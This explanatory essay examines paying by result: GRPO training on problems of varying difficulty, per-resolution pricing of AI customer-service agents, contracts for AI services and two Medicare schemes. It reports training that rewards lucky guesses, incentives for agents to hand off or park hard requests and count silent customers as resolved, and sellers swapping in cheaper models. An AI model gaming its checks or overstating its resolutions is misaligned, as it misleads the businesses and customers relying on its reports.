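None of this settles whether a model would learn more if hard problems counted for more. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a direct test using GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers had the untrained model attempt each training problem eight times, then trained separate copies on different subsets. When they divided the problems into easy, medium and hard, training on the medium ones raised scores most. Training on the easy and medium problems together raised scores more than training on the full set.

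They also compared the problems the model had solved at least once in eight attempts with those it had never solved. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per question.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.91 | 36.13 | 21.30 |
| All | 37.63 | 46.68 | 20.81 |
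| Solved at least once | 38.08 | 47.64 | 21.29 |
| Never solved | 31.88 | 35.45 | 19.74 |

Training only on the hardest problems left the three models 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points below the copies trained on the full set. The second model scored lower than it had before training. Removing the hardest problems from the full set raised each model's score by less than a point, so including them with easier problems did little harm. The third model provides little evidence either way, because even training on the full set did not improve it.

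One reason for the poor results is that a rare correct answer to a hard problem may be a lucky guess. In one example, the model correctly answered a geometry problem with just the number 40 and no reasoning. When the researchers trained a model on that problem alone, its average response shrank from 511 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 46 over 58 steps, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 65% to 48%. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives a correct guess the same credit as a solution, and GRPO gives a lone success a large score, so the training rewarded guessing even though the model was not deliberately cheating. This complicates the finding by Yang and colleagues, because extra credit for rare successes also goes to lucky guesses.

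Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, took a more favourable view of hard problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, after removing the problems that even the trained model never solved. On a mixed set, most of the gains came from easy problems. Copies trained only on hard problems improved little on them. The researchers attribute this to the model staying close to what it had learned before reinforcement learning, which worked well on easy problems and badly on hard ones.

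But hard-only training did best on a different measure, the share of test problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. On OlympiadBench, a set of advanced competition problems, this share was 68.8% before training. Training on hard problems alone raised it to 69.9%, while training on the full set lowered it to 67.9% and training on easy problems alone lowered it to 66.4%. The differences are small, and on another benchmark all three kinds of training lowered the share, hard-only training the least. When Nguyen and colleagues continued the hard-only training from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model kept gaining on problems it had never solved before, but it began to fail easy ones and its overall results got worse.

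The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can become able to solve more problems occasionally while solving fewer on the first attempt. The sets of hard problems also differed, because Nguyen and colleagues had removed the hopeless ones. On either account, a hard problem is most useful when the model can sometimes solve it. All these models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the leading systems, and the balance may differ in larger models.

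### Reweighting and ordering by difficulty

Yang and colleagues tried to correct the bias by changing the weights. Their method keeps a running estimate of the model's overall pass rate and treats problems with a pass rate below it as hard. It gives extra weight to correct answers on hard problems and to wrong answers on easy ones. Adding it to GRPO raised average scores on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 49.6 to 52.5 for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 25.7 to 27.1 for LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. With a fixed threshold of 50% instead, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 47.8, so more than half of its gain did not depend on the running estimate.

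Liao and colleagues moved weight in the opposite direction, towards problems that the model already solves more than half the time. While training Qwen3-8B-Base with 16 attempts per problem, they noticed that the pass rate on problems it had just solved all 16 times fell to about 95% after the next step. They attributed the drop to the lack of any update to maintain those skills. Some of the drop is probably chance, since a problem with a true pass rate of 95% will produce 16 passes in a row 44% of the time. Their method adds a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on fully solved problems, and it too improved results on three mathematics benchmarks. Since opposite changes both helped, better scores alone do not show that GRPO gave too little weight to hard problems in particular.

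Reweighting resembles the pricing by predicted difficulty that Carter and Whitworth proposed for the Work Programme, but a developer can measure difficulty directly from a model's pass rate on each problem, and measure it again as the model improves. A jobcentre has to predict difficulty from characteristics such as health, because it cannot watch the same person look for work eight times. However, a large enough fee would make it worthwhile to help Carol, whereas a higher weight has no effect on a problem whose eight attempts all fail, because it multiplies an update of zero.

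For those problems, developers have to change the task or the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* proposes rewriting the problems so that the model reasons backwards, which makes an occasional success more likely. It also proposes a substitute reward, based on the model's internal activity, for when all the marks are the same. The substitute reward is somewhat like paying a job-placement firm for progress short of a job, and it similarly risks rewarding activity that never leads to the outcome.

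Other developers start with easier problems and move on to harder ones as the model improves. Job services have no close equivalent, because finding Anna a job doesn't improve Carol's chances. But a model that practises on easier problems may begin to solve some that it used to fail every time, and those problems then start to produce updates.

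## AI services sold by result

Companies can sell a trained model's work by the result, and customer service is the clearest example. A business uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions and pays the software company a fee, the per-resolution price, each time the agent counts as having solved a customer's problem. If the agent fails and a member of staff takes over, the business usually pays nothing for the attempt.

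Intercom charges $0.99 for each problem that its agent, Fin, resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's guide to these charges, customers can confirm a resolution by writing something like "That helped". Intercom also assumes a resolution, and charges the same fee, if they leave after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. In April 2026 HubSpot switched from charging $1.00 per conversation to charging $0.50 per resolved conversation. Zendesk lists a price of $1.50 per automated resolution in AWS Marketplace's *Zendesk Add-Ons*, but tells businesses to ask its sales staff for the prices of the tiers it introduced in May 2026.

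| Seller | Listed fee | When a silent customer counts as a paid resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | $0.99 | The customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help |
| Zendesk | $1.50 | 72 hours pass, and a language model judges from the text that the agent solved the problem |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | 72 hours pass after the agent shared a source or took an action, and the customer did not trigger a handover to staff |

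A customer's silence often means success, since many people don't bother to thank a chatbot, but it can also mean that the customer gave up or telephoned instead. Sher confirms that Intercom charges for a frustrated customer who leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over to staff. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and does not charge if Fin's last message was a question. HubSpot has a stricter cut-off. According to its *Understand the customer agent*, a complaint or a request for a person does not change the result once 72 hours have passed.

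Zendesk has moved furthest from counting silence alone as a resolution. Under its 2024 rules, Zendesk counted some automatic replies as resolutions if nobody had answered them within 72 hours. In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one customer complained in May 2024 of about 1,300 resolutions in 30 days, "a lot of them being false". This is only one customer's account. Under the new tiers, Zendesk does not charge for a conversation that ends in silence if it fails the language model's check.

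Zendesk still runs that check itself. In the Work Programme, contractors had to meet the government's definition of a lasting job. In customer service, the seller usually writes the definition of a resolved conversation, and its software records whether a conversation meets it. Small differences in wording can then determine whether the seller charges. Under Intercom's guide, if a customer asks for a person and goes quiet while Fin is collecting details, the conversation counts as resolved and Intercom charges for it. Under the separate guide for businesses that use Fin with another company's helpdesk software, a request for a person prevents the charge.

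Intercom also charges $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the business has set up to end with a handoff to staff. In sales, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin classifies a potential buyer as meeting the business's criteria, and $0.99 when Fin classifies the buyer as not meeting them. The business writes the criteria, but Intercom's software applies them, and Intercom earns about ten times as much when the software finds that a buyer qualifies.

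Businesses can look up the conversations they paid for, but checking them takes time. Two minutes of work by someone paid $30 an hour costs $1, about as much as the fee for one conversation.

Supporters of this pricing argue that the business stops paying for failure. HubSpot's chief customer officer, Jon Dick, said, "You pay when it works, full stop." They also argue that it gives the seller a reason to improve the product. HubSpot reports that its agent resolves 65% of conversations. At that rate, HubSpot earns $32.50 from 100 conversations, down from $100, and it earns more if its agent solves more problems. Sacra's *Fin Incentivizes Instant Chat Resolution* makes the same argument about Intercom. This holds as long as the count of resolutions follows the number of problems solved, but a looser definition of a resolution would also raise the seller's income.

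### Easy and hard requests

An invented example shows how one price can steer a seller away from hard requests. Suppose the fee is $1 per resolution.

| | Easy request | Hard request |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $0.10 | $1.50 |
| Chance of success | 90% | 40% |
| Expected fee | $0.90 | $0.40 |
| Expected profit | $0.80 | −$1.10 |
| Fee needed to cover the cost | $0.11 | $3.75 |

The seller does best by attempting the easy requests and handing the hard ones to the business's staff. Yet if each success saves the business $10 of staff time, paying $3.75 for each success on a hard request would leave it $6.25 better off, or $2.50 per attempt. This assumes that failed attempts do no harm. If each failure annoyed customers enough to cost the business more than about $4.17, the gain would disappear.

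Paying $3.75 for every request would be a poor solution. The business would spend about $2.48 more on each easy request, so it would gain only if roughly half or more of its requests were hard. One fee for easy requests and another for hard ones would work better, but a seller who decided which requests were hard would earn more by calling easy ones hard. Zendesk presents its tiers as a way to avoid overpaying for simple tasks, but they depend on whether the AI finished the job and passed the check, not on how difficult the request was.

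Handing over hard requests is a mild form of creaming, because the customer still reaches someone who can help. Counting a customer's silence as success also makes parking possible. In the example, the seller could send a stock answer costing $0.10 to every hard request and profit if more than one in ten of those customers gave up, since each would count as a $1 resolution.

The prices create these incentives, but they do not show that sellers act on them. The billing guides from Intercom, Zendesk and HubSpot do not give handover rates by difficulty, and an overall resolution rate, such as HubSpot's 65%, does not distinguish failed attempts from immediate handovers. Businesses also do some of the selecting, since HubSpot lets them choose which conversations reach the agent and suggests using it for common questions while staff handle complex ones. A fair test would compare how often an agent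 hands over similar requests under different prices. HubSpot's pricing change in April 2026 makes this possible if someone has records from before and after it.

The fee also goes to the seller, not the AI. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Teaming Up with AI* that an AI agent's response to incentives depends on its training. A per-resolution price would therefore lead to creaming or parking through the seller's decisions, such as when the agent should hand over a request or how much computing a request may use.

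### Research on contracts for AI services

Much of the recent research on paying for AI by performance addresses a different problem. A business that asks for an expensive model usually cannot see which model produced an answer, so the seller can substitute a cheaper one. Paying only for good answers gives the seller less reason to do this, but somebody has to judge the answers, and judging them carefully can cost more than it saves.

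In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) proposed that the buyer run a cheap check on every answer and announce in advance which results will lead to a thorough one. They tried this on data from 805 prompts and three OpenAI models. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the thorough check was whether it beat a reference answer from another model.

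Under the best contract, the buyer inspected only the short answers. It paid $0.47 for a short answer that beat the reference, nothing for a short answer that did not, and $0.03 for any long answer. With these payments, the seller profited most by using GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. Assuming a winning answer was worth $2, the buyer gained $1.00 on average, 14% more than under the closest alternative without selective inspection.

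Selective inspection does not always leave the buyer better off. Suppose a good model costs the seller $1 to run and gives the buyer $2 of value, a bad one costs nothing and is worth nothing, and the buyer can tell them apart only with a $1 inspection. The buyer has to spend $1 on the inspection and pay the seller $1, so it gains nothing. The method also requires the buyer to know how often each model would pass each check. In this theory, the seller picks one model for all the work, so it cannot favour easy cases.

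In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026), the buyer can leave at any time. A buyer who needs only one problem solved may stop after the first success, so the seller earns one fee however many attempts it takes. In one set of results, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost more than three times as much per attempt and about 2.75 times as much per success. A seller on a fixed fee would therefore prefer Sonnet, and the buyer would wait through an average of 2 attempts instead of 1.6.

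Velasevic and colleagues' solution is to base payment on the whole record of passes and failures, and on how likely each of the two models would have been to produce it. They proved that such a contract can make the better model the seller's best choice no matter when the buyer decides to leave. Their theory allows a seller to send different requests to different models, so it could in principle describe a seller who parks hard requests with a cheap model. But it compares only two ways of assigning requests, both fixed in advance, and does not let the seller refuse a task.

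Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, did allow a choice among cases, but gave it to the employee supervising the AI agent rather than to the AI or its seller. They simulated a firm in which language models played the employees. They took work that the agent had already finished and calculated which pieces an employee would submit if each correct one earned a bonus and each defective one risked a fine. The employee had an imperfect signal of whether a piece was correct and submitted it only if the expected bonus exceeded the expected fine.

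| Employees' instructions | Payment | Correct deliveries per week | Wrong deliveries per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI working | By tokens used | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Get correct results cheaply | By tokens used | 38.3 | 61.3 |
| Get correct results cheaply | Bonuses and fines | 19.4 | 2.9 |

With the second set of instructions, bonuses and fines cut wrong deliveries by 95%, but also cut correct ones by about half. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage a wrong delivery does. In the main scenario, the firm went from losing $14,746 a week to making $275, but with other assumptions about the value of a task it would still have lost money. The calculation also gave every piece of work the same starting chance of being correct, however hard the task, so it cannot show whether employees would hold back a larger share of their correct work on hard tasks.

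Another part of the study found something closer to parking. Employees told to get correct results cheaply used less than half as many tokens on software repairs as those who kept the AI working, and their overall success rate was almost the same. But success on easy repairs rose from 62.2% to 66.7%, while success on hard ones fell from 39.8% to 25.0%. One reason was that the employees sometimes accepted a faulty repair too early.

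This is weak evidence about incentives. The main comparison used only 13 repair tasks, and success did not fall on hard mathematics problems. Xu and colleagues had also told the employees when to continue and when to stop. When the employees received only the goal, both groups succeeded 37.5% of the time, so the extra instructions may have caused the drop on hard repairs.

### Two Medicare schemes

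The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has begun paying by result for technology-supported care. CMS runs Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and some disabled people. Its ten-year trial, ACCESS, covers conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. The trial began on 5 July 2026 with more than 180 organisations, according to American Action Forum's *Medicare's ACCESS Model Goes Live*. The organisations may use AI, but they must register as Medicare providers and appoint a physician to oversee care.

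CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets a maximum payment for each patient, such as $360 in the first year for early heart and metabolic conditions or $180 for depression and anxiety. CMS pays up to half of its share in monthly instalments and withholds the rest until the patient's 12 months end. An organisation can earn the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet all their required targets. CMS may deduct money if too many patients get substitute treatment elsewhere.

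Several rules discourage organisations from picking easy patients. A patient can meet a target by improving from their own starting point, without reaching a healthy level. For example, someone who starts with a systolic blood pressure of 160 needs to get down to 145, although the eventual goal is below 130. Patients who drop out stay in the count, so an organisation cannot improve its results by driving them away. CMS will also publish each organisation's results, adjusted for its patients' risks, according to its *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*.

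Some patients will still meet their targets more easily than others. A patient who starts at 132 can meet the blood-pressure target with a fall of 3 points, because any reading below 130 also counts. Patients with high cholesterol or prediabetes have additional targets and count as failures for payment if they miss any one of them, yet the maximum fee is the same. An organisation confident of reaching 50% also has little financial reason to spend more on the patients least likely to improve, beyond the care and reporting it must provide to keep billing. The provider in the German impact bond similarly stopped recruiting once it reached its target.

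The payment rule does not subtract the improvements that would have happened anyway. However, CMS may randomly assign a small share of applicants to a control group, which would let it estimate the scheme's effect separately. The first patients' 12 months run until July 2027, so CMS has not yet settled any of the withheld payments.

Under its other scheme, Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), CMS pays technology firms a share of the Medicare spending they prevent instead of a fixed fee. The firms use AI to help review requests for selected treatments in six states. If a doctor did not seek approval beforehand, the firm reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. For each claim refused at that stage, CMS calculates the firm's payment by taking what Medicare would have paid and applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the firm's accuracy and speed. For requests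 made in advance, the saving is the number of unpaid requests multiplied by an average payment, as LexBlog explains.

A firm paid this way has reason to concentrate on expensive treatments, which may be where most of the waste is, and to refuse doubtful cases. A mistaken refusal that nobody challenges looks like a saving, much as a customer who gives up looks like a resolved case. CMS has not changed the rules on what Medicare covers, and a licensed clinician must review every refused request before the firm issues the refusal, according to Ensemble's *The WISeR Model*. The payment formula for refused claims does not include patients' health, but CMS plans to monitor hospital admissions and deaths, as Federal Budget IQ reports, and to compare the scheme's results with those of a matched group.
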